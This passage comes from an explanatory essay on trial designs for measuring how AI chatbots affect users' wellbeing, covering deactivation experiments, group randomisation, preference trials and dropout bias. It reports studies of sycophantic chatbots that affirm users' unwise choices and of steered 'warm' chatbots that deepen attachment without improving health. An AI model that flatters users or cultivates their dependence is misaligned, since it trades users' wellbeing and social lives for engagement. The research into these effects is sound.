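| Small-talk chatbot | +4 | +2 |

The effect of the system is the difference between the rows, which is 9 − 4 = 5 points among people who expect help and 5 − 2 = 3 points among those who don't, or 4 on average. The effect of expectation is the difference between the columns, which is 9 − 5 = 4 points with the support chatbot and 4 − 2 = 2 points with small talk, or 3 on average.

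The interaction is the difference between those differences:

interaction = (9 − 4) − (5 − 2) = 2 points

The support chatbot adds 2 points more for people who expect it to help, perhaps because they take its exercises more seriously. The total gain of 9 points consists of 2 points that people gained even with small talk and no special hopes, 3 from the chatbot itself, 2 from expectation and 2 from the combination of chatbot and expectation. In an unblinded trial whose control group had small talk and no reason for hope, the groups would differ by 7 points, and researchers might attribute the whole difference to the chatbot.

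The interaction is hard to measure precisely. With 400 people in each of the four groups and an SD of 20 points, the margin of error is about 2 points for the average effect of the system and about 4 for the interaction. The trial would probably detect the 4-point effect of the system, but it could easily miss the 2-point interaction.

Telling people that a chatbot should help also tells them what the researchers hope to find, so the effect of expectation in the table includes any demand effect. After a week of small talk about films, a participant may also stop believing that her chatbot is treating her anxiety. Researchers would need to ask participants about their expectations at the start and again during the trial, to check that these still differ between the table's two columns.

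The design usually involves deception too, which is harder to justify with distressed people than with students doing a target-clicking task. Researchers might avoid most of the deception by giving each group different but true information. One group could read about the gains that Angelucci and colleagues found with an app in Mexico, and the other could read about the trial in which AI advice did no more for wellbeing than a chat about hobbies. Everyone could read both accounts at the end.

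von Felten and colleagues filled only half of such a table. They left out a mouse with real AI support on purpose, because the same students used every version and a real benefit in one round could have affected the next. A trial that assigned each person to just one chatbot would not have that problem.

### Does a lasting placebo gain count?

Suppose the points a user gained from expectation are still there after a year, and she sees her friends more often and sleeps well because she believed a chatbot would help. Hedonists would count this as a gain, and so would desire theorists, because she wanted to be less anxious and now is. Objective list theorists might regret her false belief about why she improved, but they would still value her friendships.

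Not every higher score is a gain of this kind. Someone who believes in her chatbot may look back on an unchanged week and sincerely judge it more kindly, much as the students found an unchanged mouse smoother, even though she felt no better during the week. Asking people how they feel several times a day would help to separate feeling better from remembering the week more kindly, because it leaves less room for reinterpreting the past.

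A placebo gain may also depend on the chatbot's reputation. If newspapers later report that it works no better than small talk, new users may expect less and benefit less. A trial run when public enthusiasm is at its peak could overestimate how much the same chatbot will help later users, even if every participant answered truthfully.

Counting placebo gains in a product's favour also gives its maker a reason to exaggerate its benefits. Exaggeration can do harm that a comparison of average scores can miss. For instance, some people might put off therapy because they trust an app that does little for them. A placebo gain that persists when the product is described honestly is therefore worth more than one that depends on hype.

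For a health service choosing between the two chatbots in the table, the 5-point difference among hopeful people is probably the useful figure. Its patients would have some hope whichever chatbot it offered, and hopeful people improve by 9 points with the support chatbot and 4 with small talk. The 3-point difference among people who expect nothing would understate what patients gain from the better system, and the 9 points would overstate it by including improvements that small talk and hope could largely have produced.

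## Experiments that take AI away from people who use it

Most trials of AI and wellbeing give people a chatbot and then measure how they fare. In a deactivation experiment, researchers instead recruit people who already use a product and pay a randomly chosen group of them to stop for a time. If the product has been improving their lives, the people who stop should end up worse off than those who carry on.

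### Why giving people AI is no longer enough

A trial that introduces people to AI needs participants who don't already use it, and such people are becoming scarce. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, expect this to make such trials increasingly difficult. Adults who have avoided chatbots are probably unusual in other ways, such as their age, their job or how much they trust technology.

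Researchers can instead recruit ordinary people and withhold one particular app from the control group, but they can't stop that group from opening a free chatbot. If the app and the free chatbots work equally well, the trial will find only part of the effect of using AI:

measured effect = effect of using AI × (share using AI in the app group − share using AI in the control group)

Suppose using a chatbot raises wellbeing by 0.2 SD, and 90% of the app group and 50% of the control group use one. The measured effect is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 SD, which is too small for most trials to detect. A health service deciding whether to buy the app may want this figure, because its patients have free chatbots too. But it understates the benefit of using a chatbot by more than half, so researchers need to record which chatbots the control group used and how often.

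Four-week trials of new users also reveal little about established users, because they miss effects that build up slowly. Someone in her third year with a chatbot may have stopped asking her sister for advice or forgotten how to plan a week's meals, while a new user is still finding out what it can do.

### The Facebook experiments

Economists developed this kind of experiment to study social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users reported higher wellbeing than the control group. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They also knew less about the news, which an objective list theorist would count as a loss.

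The researchers compared these effects with how much money people wanted in exchange for giving up Facebook. Economists usually measure this by asking each person for the lowest payment she would accept, then drawing an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her answer, she gets the money and has to quit. Otherwise she keeps the product and gets nothing. Her best strategy is to answer honestly. If her true minimum is 50 dollars, claiming 70 would make her miss an offer of 60, while claiming 30 may force her to quit for 40.

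People wanted a substantial payment to give up Facebook, even though using it made them feel slightly worse on average. After four weeks without it, they valued it less than the control group did, and they used it much less afterwards. Allcott and colleagues therefore suggest that the usual measures of a product's value to consumers may be too high. People may have valued Facebook less because they had overestimated how much they would miss it. They may also have lost the habit, in which case the lower valuation doesn't prove that the earlier one was a mistake.

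*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) reports a far larger repeat of the experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week.

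Having the control group quit for a week means that everyone has joined a study about quitting and gone through the same process. This makes it less likely that the two groups will answer differently because they see the study differently, or that disappointed controls will drop out. The drawback is that it shortens the contrast between the groups to five weeks.

Staying off Facebook improved a combined score for happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Both effects are small. Averaged over the two platforms and three questions, they are equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

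Phone data from some participants showed that people who quit Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones overall. Those who quit Instagram did not detectably reduce their total phone time. The trial therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps, and provides little evidence about life without a phone.

Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, so the results may not apply to other users. The researchers also used their data to test the methods most earlier studies relied on. Comparing users with one another, or following the same people over time, gave estimates that were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

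### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on AI between May and July 2026. They screened 7,900 US users of ChatGPT through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. Eligible users had used ChatGPT for at least a month, used it for at least 15 minutes a day, and had it as their main AI assistant. They also had to use the Chrome browser and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers assigned 306 of the 625 participants to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day.

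Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. A fifth of participants said they had never used AI for social purposes.

A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, so participants couldn't switch from ChatGPT to a competitor in Chrome. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Of those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully. Participants who used a different assistant on their phones would have counted as compliant unless they admitted it, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

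The table shows how the two-week group changed from its starting scores, relative to the one-day group. The last three rows come from short daily surveys.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.05 |
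| Daily social interactions | +0.15 | 0.01 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |

People who went without AI became slightly less lonely and saw other people more. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for loneliness runs from −0.19 to −0.01 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Their emotional state and general psychological wellbeing did not change significantly, but the trial was designed to detect effects of 0.3 SD and could have missed smaller ones.

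The paper's abstract describes the increase in time spent socialising as significant, which slightly overstates the result. The average difference over the two weeks was not significant, but the gaps between the groups in time spent socialising and number of interactions both grew significantly from day to day. We would expect this if people were gradually changing their habits, and it is evidence against the idea that participants were just enjoying the novelty of a break.

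Zhao and colleagues propose that AI displaces human contact even when people use it for practical tasks. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of ringing her mother misses the rest of their conversation. At the end, 7.7% of written responses from the two-week group mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. About 42% described better social interactions, and another 42% little or no change. An exploratory analysis linked more socialising after one week to less loneliness after two, though other changes in people's lives could explain this link.

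The effect on loneliness did not depend on how much time people usually spent with AI each day. If displacement were the explanation, heavy users should have gained most from stopping. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more. The researchers suggest this is because AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time. That is possible, but account age was not randomised, and people who signed up early also differ from later users in other ways.

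Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 people answered another survey. The two-week group was still less lonely, now by 0.16 SD, and reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives. Emotional state and general wellbeing still did not differ significantly.

The group also reported using AI less than the one-day group did (−0.43 SD), but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. Those records cover fewer people and only one product, so they don't disprove the self-reports. Still, people who were paid to give up AI may have wanted to appear to have changed their habits, and the same wish could have affected what they reported about loneliness.

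OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, helped pay participants through a research grant. According to the paper, OpenAI had no say in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, and it is unlikely to have wanted the main result.

### What would have counted as a benefit

If the people who stopped using AI had become, for example, more anxious, less satisfied with their lives or lonelier than the one-day group, that would have been evidence that AI benefits its users. The decline would have needed to last beyond the first few days, since almost anyone is irritated at first by losing a tool they use at work. The evidence would have been stronger still if the decline had disappeared once people had AI back.

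Loneliness moved in the opposite direction, so on that outcome the trial is evidence against a benefit. The results for mood and general wellbeing are not evidence either way. The trial also didn't measure some of the most obvious possible benefits. For example, it recorded how many hours people worked but not how much they got done. Someone who finishes a dreaded tax return with an AI's help may be better off in a way that a loneliness scale wouldn't detect.

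### Stopping is not the reverse of starting

A deactivation experiment can make AI look more beneficial than it is. A user who has arranged her work around AI may struggle without it for two weeks, even if she would have been just as happy if she had never started using it. Similarly, a habitual coffee drinker who quits gets a headache, but this doesn't show that coffee prevents headaches in people who have never drunk it.

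The opposite mistake is also possible, because people can keep a benefit after they lose the product. In the Mexican trial by Angelucci and colleagues, women seem to have kept their gains after losing most of the app at three months. A deactivation experiment that began then would have found no effect, and researchers might have concluded that the app was useless.

Harm can persist in the same way. If a man has drifted away from his friends during two years of evenings with a chatbot, two weeks without it won't restore those friendships. A short deactivation experiment therefore estimates the effect of using AI for the next two weeks, given the effects of earlier use. That estimate is relevant to a current user deciding whether to take a break, but not to a parent deciding whether a child should start.

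The payment also affects who takes part. Everybody in the study by Zhao and colleagues was willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week. Someone with dyslexia who relies on ChatGPT for every email might want 200 dollars, and so wouldn't take part. If the people who gain most from AI also ask for the most money, the experiment will tend to understate AI's benefits.

The participants knew whether they were giving up AI for a day or a fortnight. Many people believe that a break from technology is good for them, so someone who has just spent two weeks without AI might look harder for benefits. She might also make more effort to see friends because she thinks that is the point of a break. The one-day control group reduces this problem, since everyone had agreed to give up AI, but people probably expect less benefit from one day than from two weeks.

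Finally, the two-week group could earn 80 dollars for complying and the one-day group only 5.71 dollars. The prospect of an extra 74 dollars might make people more cheerful or more willing to go out. Researchers could address much of this by paying a comparison group the same 80 dollars to give up something else for two weeks, such as online video. Both groups would then earn the same money, make a sacrifice and have some reason to feel virtuous, although giving up the other activity would have its own effects.

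### Quitting alone and quitting together

The deactivation experiments so far estimate what happens when one person stops using a product while nearly everyone around her continues. The effect can differ greatly from what would happen if they all stopped, because one person's use can affect other people, which statisticians call interference.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024, later published in the American Economic Review) shows how large the difference can be between quitting social media alone and quitting with others. More than 1,000 US college students answered questions about TikTok and Instagram, with real payments at stake. They first said how much they would need to be paid to quit for four weeks while others carried on. They then gave a figure for quitting when all other participating students at their university had also been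 offered money to quit. Finally, they put a price on having every participant at their university quit, themselves included.

| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted when others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

The average user wanted money to give up TikTok but would have paid to get rid of it for everyone. Bursztyn and colleagues explain this with two different comparisons. Let u(1, X) be what TikTok is worth to a student who uses it when a share X of the others do. Let u(0, X) be how she fares if she doesn't use it while they do, and set her position at zero if nobody uses it. Then:

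value of having TikTok when others have it = u(1, X) − u(0, X) = $55

value of TikTok's existence = u(1, X) − 0 = −$24

Subtracting the first line from the second gives u(0, X) = −$79. On these averages, compared with TikTok not existing, a student is $24 worse off if she and everyone else have it, and $79 worse off if everyone else has it and she doesn't, so she keeps using it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. The most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wanted gone was the fear of missing out.

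Dislike of technology in general doesn't seem to explain the result, because students clearly valued the existence of map apps. People who didn't use the platforms also suffered from them. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy paper by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that 83% of the students who did not use TikTok would pay something to have their campus quit.

The size of the trap is less certain. About 60% of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to quit, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. In the Instagram survey, students thought the mass deactivation had about a 45% chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so the averages may understate the trap. But about half of those who started the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study, and they might have answered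 differently. These sums measure students' preferences rather than their wellbeing, so they can't be added to the wellbeing scores from the Facebook trials.

Chatbots could resemble either TikTok or maps, but Bursztyn and colleagues did not study them. A student who gives up AI while her classmates use it for every essay might fall behind, worry about her grades and report lower wellbeing. In a deactivation experiment, this would count in AI's favour. But if the whole class gave it up, nobody would fall behind. A trial of individuals could therefore find that AI benefits each of its users even though the class as a whole would be happier without it.

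Interference could also hide some of AI's harm. A man who stops using ChatGPT may want to talk through a problem but find his colleagues all busy with their own chatbots. If his colleagues had stopped too, they might all have talked to one another, and loneliness might have fallen by more than 0.10 SD. When he does find a colleague to talk to, that colleague may enjoy the conversation or find it an unwelcome interruption, but the trial by Zhao and colleagues didn't measure these effects.

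### Randomising whole groups

To learn what happens when everybody stops using AI, researchers have to randomise whole groups, such as workplaces, university halls or school classes. Half of the groups go without AI while the rest keep it, and the researchers compare average wellbeing between the two halves. The groups need to be fairly separate, because a student whose hall has quit can still feel left out if friends in another hall use AI.

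Facebook's early rollout provides similar evidence without random assignment. The company opened its site to one college after another in 2004 and 2005, so whole campuses got access at different times. Allcott and colleagues cite a study of that rollout by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, which found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. That is about 40% more than the 0.060 SD that individuals gained by quitting in 2020. We would expect a larger effect on whole campuses if Facebook also harmed people by surrounding them with other users. But the site had no news feed then and all its users were students, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

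The main cost of randomising groups is precision. People in the same workplace share a boss, a workload and a local winter, so their scores resemble one another, and each additional colleague provides less new information than a stranger would. The usual correction is:

effective sample size = number of people ÷ (1 + (people per group − 1) × correlation within groups)

With 40 workplaces of 50 people each and a correlation of 0.05 within workplaces, the 2,000 participants provide as much information as 2,000 ÷ 3.45, or about 580, independent participants. The margin of error for the difference between the two halves is then about ±0.16 SD, too wide to detect an effect of 0.10 SD. Adding workplaces would help much more than adding people to the same 40.

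Researchers can also randomise twice. They might randomly assign each workplace to have none, a tenth or nine-tenths of its people stop using AI, and then randomly choose who stops. Comparing the people who stop with people in workplaces where nobody does would show the effect of quitting nearly alone (in the one-tenth workplaces) and of quitting together (in the nine-tenths workplaces). Comparing the few who keep AI in the nine-tenths workplaces with the same group would show how much of AI's value depends on other people having it too.

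## Trials that measure what users want beside how they fare

Allcott and colleagues found that how much users valued Facebook conflicted with its effect on their wellbeing. They could see this only because they measured both in one trial. Researchers can do the same with AI by randomly assigning people to an AI system or an alternative, then measuring how much they want what they got and how they are doing.

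People show what they want when they choose between versions, rate them, say what they would pay to keep one, or ask to continue. Random assignment matters for these measures too, because a trial collects ratings from people who would otherwise have deleted the app without leaving a review.

| Compared with the alternative, users | Their wellbeing is | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Want the AI system more | Higher | A benefit on almost any account of wellbeing |
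| Want it more | No higher | A liked product; a benefit only if getting what one wants is enough |
| Don't want it more | Higher | A benefit that users overlook or find tedious, as with physiotherapy exercises; few may keep it up after the trial |
| Don't want it more | No higher | No case for a benefit |

Users' wellbeing counts as "no higher" only if the trial was precise enough to rule out a worthwhile gain. Otherwise, any popular product will seem liked but useless if the trial is small enough.

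### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough trial of this kind, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to vary in even steps how hard a chatbot tries to befriend its user, as a drug trial varies a dose.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which pass through many layers before it produces a reply. A steering vector is a further list of numbers that researchers add at one layer:

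steered activity = normal activity + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was warm, with humour, apparent emotion and interest in the user, and the other was formal and impersonal. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the formal one more likely. The trial applied five doses of the vector, set by the multiplier λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model now well behind the best ones.

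Written instructions would have been simpler than a steering vector, but users can talk a chatbot out of them. When simulated users asked for a different style, chatbots with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Steered chatbots moved by less than 0.25 points, though they were tested at stronger doses than the trial used. The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users whether or not they are right, so differences between the doses may come partly from sycophancy.

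The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, representative of the census by age, gender and race. They talked to their assigned version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or UK politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the warm versions (λ above zero) with the cold ones (λ below zero).

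| Outcome | Warm minus cold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| How likeable (0–100) | +5.4 | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| How helpful (0–100) | +0.2 | −1.9 to 2.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 | p < 0.001 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Positive mood after a conversation (points) | +2.5 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
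| Emotional health after four weeks (SD) | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after four weeks (SD) | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

The emotional health measure combines questions on wellbeing, depression and anxiety, and the social health measure combines questions on loneliness and social ties. People preferred the warm versions and felt a little better just after using them, but a month later they were doing no better than people who had used the cold versions. The interval for emotional health is narrow enough to rule out all but a tiny advantage for the warm versions.

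The appeal of the warm versions also faded. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because people grew to like the cold versions. The lift in mood after a conversation with a warm version shrank by 0.12 points per session, or about 2.3 points over the month. AI companies usually train their models on people's ratings of single conversations, which Kirk and colleagues argue overestimates how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run.

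A warmth dose of 0.5 produced the most engagement and attachment, while the full dose put people off somewhat. The researchers scored 100 models and found that the typical one released in 2025 corresponds to a dose of about 0.28.

### Wanting it more while liking it less

Participants' sadness when the week's conversations ended rose over the month, slightly faster with the warm versions. Wanting and liking can diverge, as in Berridge's account of addiction. Kirk and colleagues looked for this divergence and found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they called a signal of dependency. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one.

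"Dependency" seems a strong word for this. The researchers sorted people by whether each trend went up or down, however slightly, and measured "wanting" with a single question about sadness. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and someone finishing an enjoyable evening class might answer the same way.

The researchers also included a test that didn't rely on self-report. At the end, participants could leave at once or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time for no extra pay. Forty-four percent stayed, with no significant overall difference between the warm and cold groups. The researchers asked about willingness to pay only in a small preliminary study, not in the main trial.

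The paper's abstract goes further than the randomised comparison when it states that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit. Everyone in the main trial had a chatbot. For a comparison with hardly any use, Kirk and colleagues turned to a separate study of 1,506 people who had one conversation and then none for a month, but chance did not decide who joined which study. Compared with that group, people who discussed personal matters for a month had about the same emotional health. Those who debated politics came out 0.09 SD better, which sits awkwardly with "no benefit". (The paper prints an interval of 0.08 to 0.25 for this figure, so there may be a misprint.)

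The study randomly assigned conversation topics, and participants assigned personal topics fared slightly worse than those assigned political ones, by 0.06 SD. The researchers suggest that talking to an AI about feelings may take time from something more useful, without doing direct harm.

### A chatbot that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) isolated flattery more directly. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that agreement might cause some harm.

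People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations, and more understood, than people who used the neutral one. They also came closer to valuing the chatbot's advice as much as that of friends and family, with the gap between the two 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD). But emotional wellbeing did not differ between the groups, and people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (0.20 SD).

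Participants spent as much time with other people as before, so the researchers think the change was in how those meetings felt. Somebody who has just had instant agreement from a chatbot may find a friend's questions tiresome. This explanation is plausible, but social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome. The trial also compared the flattering chatbot with a neutral one, so flattery may have lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations may have raised it.

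Another 500 people each had short conversations with all three versions, unlabeled, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Together these results resemble the "liked product" pattern in the table, with some sign of harm. But the results on preference and wellbeing come from different people. Perhaps those who would choose the sycophantic version do well with it, and satisfaction fell among people who would never have chosen it. To find out, researchers have to measure preference and wellbeing in the same people.

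### Letting chance decide who may choose

A doubly randomised preference trial uses two random draws to measure both what users want and how they fare. The first determines who may choose between two treatments, and the second assigns one of the two to everyone else.

Suppose the treatments are a warm chatbot and a plain one, and the outcome is the gain on the WHO-5 wellbeing scale. These figures are invented:

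| | Warm chatbot | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People who could choose | +7 (60% chose it) | +5 (40% chose it) |
| People whom chance assigned | +5 | +5 |

An ordinary trial would measure only the bottom row and find no difference between the chatbots. The warm chatbot's 2-point lead is in the top row, which is all a customer survey would measure. Neither study would show that users prefer the warm chatbot but fare no better with it.

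Because chance decided who could choose, about 60% of the people without a choice would also have picked the warm chatbot. Those whom chance gave the warm chatbot are therefore a mixture of 60% who wanted it and 40% who didn't:

5 = 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × (gain of people who wanted plain but got warm)

People who wanted the plain chatbot but got the warm one therefore gained (5 − 4.2) ÷ 0.4 = 2 points. By the same reasoning, people who wanted the warm chatbot but got the plain one gained (5 − 0.4 × 5) ÷ 0.6 = 5 points. So those who wanted the warm chatbot gained 7 points with it and 5 with the plain one, while those who wanted the plain chatbot gained 5 points with it and 2 with the warm one.

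effect of the warm chatbot, averaged over everyone = 5 − 5 = 0

effect of getting the one you wanted = [(7 − 5) + (5 − 2)] ÷ 2 = 2.5 points

Walter, Turner and colleagues (2017) give these formulas in *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* for a trial in which everybody has a preference. Barnow, Wing and Clark (2017) point out in *What Can We Learn From A Doubly Randomized Preference Trial?* that the design also gives the effect on people who would take up a treatment and on people who would not. Here the warm chatbot raises scores by 2 points among those who would choose it and lowers them by 3 among those who wouldn't, so the average effect is zero. The near-zero result of Kirk and colleagues could in principle conceal similar opposing effects. They asked people beforehand how friendly an AI should be and adjusted for the answers, but this doesn't show whether people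 who wanted warmth gained from it.

The calculation assumes that people who want the warm chatbot gain 7 points whether they chose it or were randomly assigned it. If choosing is itself good for people, the 2.5 points include some of that benefit. Researchers can check this by asking all participants for their preference before randomization, though people may answer carelessly when nothing depends on their answer. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) proposes trials that give participants a reason to answer truthfully.

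### What the design has shown in medicine

The *Doubly Randomized Preference Trial of Prolonged Exposure Versus Sertraline* (2018) compared a talking therapy with an antidepressant in 200 people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Before stating a preference, everyone watched videos that explained how each treatment works, how effective it is and what side effects it may have, so their preferences were better informed than those of most people who download an app.

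Patients who got the treatment they wanted were more likely to stick to it and to lose their diagnosis. They also reported less depression and anxiety, by 0.40 to 0.72 SD across the self-reported symptom scales. But getting the preferred treatment made no significant difference to the main outcome, severity as rated by interviewers who didn't know the assignments. The main analysis also compared patients who got their preference with those who did not, without accounting for which treatment they received. Since 61% preferred the therapy, patients who got their preference were more likely to have had the therapy, which did better than the drug on several measures. Some of the apparent benefit of preference may therefore be due to the therapy. The formula above avoids this problem by giving equal weight to the people who prefer each treatment, so any general advantage of one treatment cancels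 out.

Preference effects are hard to measure precisely. Walter and colleagues reanalysed a trial of surgery and medication for heavy menstrual bleeding, with outcomes for 227 women. Surgery had a clear effect of 12.1 points (standard error 1.5). The effect of getting the preferred treatment was estimated at 0.9 points (standard error 6.6), which gives almost no information about its true size. One reason for the imprecision was that 90 of the 130 women who could choose their treatment had no preference.

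A trial of the two invented chatbots could estimate the preference effect more precisely if everyone had a preference, but with 2,000 people, half of them free to choose, and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would still be about 3.7 points. Reliably detecting the 2.5-point effect would take about 9,000 people, or somewhat fewer if the researchers adjusted for starting scores.

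### Only informed preferences count

A desire theorist who thinks that only informed desires, and perhaps only lasting ones, count toward wellbeing can object that none of these results shows users wanting something that isn't good for them. The 500 people who sampled three chatbots spent only a few minutes with each and didn't know that the one they liked might make their friends seem less satisfying, so their choice doesn't show what they would want if they knew.

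This objection is useful because researchers can test it by asking people to choose again under better conditions.

The simplest way is to ask people again after they have used each version for several weeks, in random order, by having them choose one to keep. If the 54.6% who favoured sycophancy after a few minutes fell to 30% after two months, the early choice would have been a poor guide to what people want. The warm versions lost appeal over time, which suggests that a fall of some size is likely. But using a chatbot can also make people want it. Warm versions raised people's intention to seek AI companionship, and people given cold versions came to like them more. If each group ends up wanting whichever version it has used, asking again after long use won't show which preference was the real one.

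Researchers could also ask users whether they still want the chatbot after two weeks without any version of it. If they don't, their earlier wish to continue was probably habit or a passing dislike of losing things. A preference that lasts through the break looks more stable. But a break can also mislead, since people may forget how much the chatbot helped on a bad night, so it would be sensible to ask again a week after they get it back.

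A more demanding test is to show people their own results before they choose between versions. Someone who has used two versions in alternating fortnights could see her average mood and loneliness with each. But one person's results are noisy. If her daily mood varies with an SD of 15 points out of 100, then after 28 days with each version, the difference between her two mood averages has a margin of error of about 8 points, even if her mood on one day is unrelated to her mood on the next. Most real differences would be smaller than that, so she should also see the average results for everyone in the trial, with the uncertainty clearly stated.

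Showing people a chart of their loneliness may also hint at which answer the researchers want. Researchers could show this chart to a random half of participants and show the other half a chart of when they used the chatbot. The difference between the two groups' choices would estimate how much the information matters, although it would still include any effect of the hint. Ibrahim and colleagues call for similar tests of whether warning people about the consequences of sycophancy, or being open about a chatbot's style, would change what they pick. They doubt that measures aimed at users will be enough and expect developers will have to change the models themselves.

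If most people still chose the warm chatbot knowing that it had done nothing for their mood, desire theorists would have a good case that it benefits its users. Unchanged questionnaire scores couldn't refute that case, because they don't measure whether people get what they want.

### Whose idea of a good life?

The opposite worry is that researchers will substitute their own idea of a good life for the user's. A widower might talk to a chatbot every evening and want to continue because he enjoys the conversations, even though he has seen that his loneliness score hasn't changed in a year. A researcher who records him as "liked product, no benefit" has decided that the score matters more than his considered opinion.

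Researchers can build such a judgement into a trial through their choice of measures. Kirk and colleagues describe people as showing signs of dependency when they are sadder to stop but find the conversations less exciting. They acknowledge that excitement also fades in good marriages while attachment grows, but they think the chatbot is different because people felt less understood by it over time and gained no health benefit. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on the researchers' view of what a relationship is for.

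Still, deferring to users entirely would make the trial pointless, since any product that people kept using would pass. When a company advertises relief from loneliness, checking whether its customers are less lonely is hardly paternalistic. Paternalism is a stronger objection to using a trial's results to take a product away from adults who have seen those results and still want it.

A partial solution is to ask participants, before they are randomly assigned, what they hope the AI system will do for them, and to make progress towards that goal one of the main outcomes. The widower, for example, might have written that he wanted someone to talk to about cricket. Researchers would report this progress alongside the standard questionnaires and people's later choices, without merging them into one score. If most users of a companion app say at the start that they want to feel less lonely, and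 they feel no less lonely after three months, the app has failed by their own standard.

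## Dropout and what it can do to a result

Checking an app against its users' own goals works only if disappointed users still answer surveys three months later. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start of a trial, but researchers can compare only the people who answer at the end. Attrition means that participants leave before researchers measure the outcome. It is differential when one group loses more people than the other, or different kinds of people. The remaining groups may then differ by more than chance.

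Suppose a chatbot has no effect at all, and 100 people get it while another 100 wait. In each group, half would score 60 on the WHO-5 at the end and half would score 40, so both groups would average 50. But 20 of the low scorers in the chatbot group decide that it isn't helping and ignore the final survey. The remaining 80 average 52.5, so the chatbot seems to have raised wellbeing by 2.5 points. The general rule is:

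error in a group's average = share who left × (average of those who stayed − average of those who left)

In this example, the error is 0.2 × (52.5 − 40) = 2.5 points. Equal dropout rates wouldn't necessarily prevent this error. If the waiting list also lost 20 people, but they were high scorers who felt fine and had lost interest in the app, its average would fall to 47.5 and the false gain would double to 5 points.

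Dropout is a particular risk in chatbot trials because participants usually join online and can leave by ignoring an email. People who have given up on the chatbot may see no reason to answer surveys about it, while people on a waiting list still expect to get a free app. *Data Missing Not at Random in Mobile Health Research* (Goldberg, Bolt and Davidson, 2021) argues that people who drop out of an app group have probably benefited less than those who stay. Some may leave because they already feel better, but the researchers think this is less likely.

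Quitting the product is different from quitting the study. A participant who deletes the app but still answers the surveys causes no bias, because an intention-to-treat analysis includes her.

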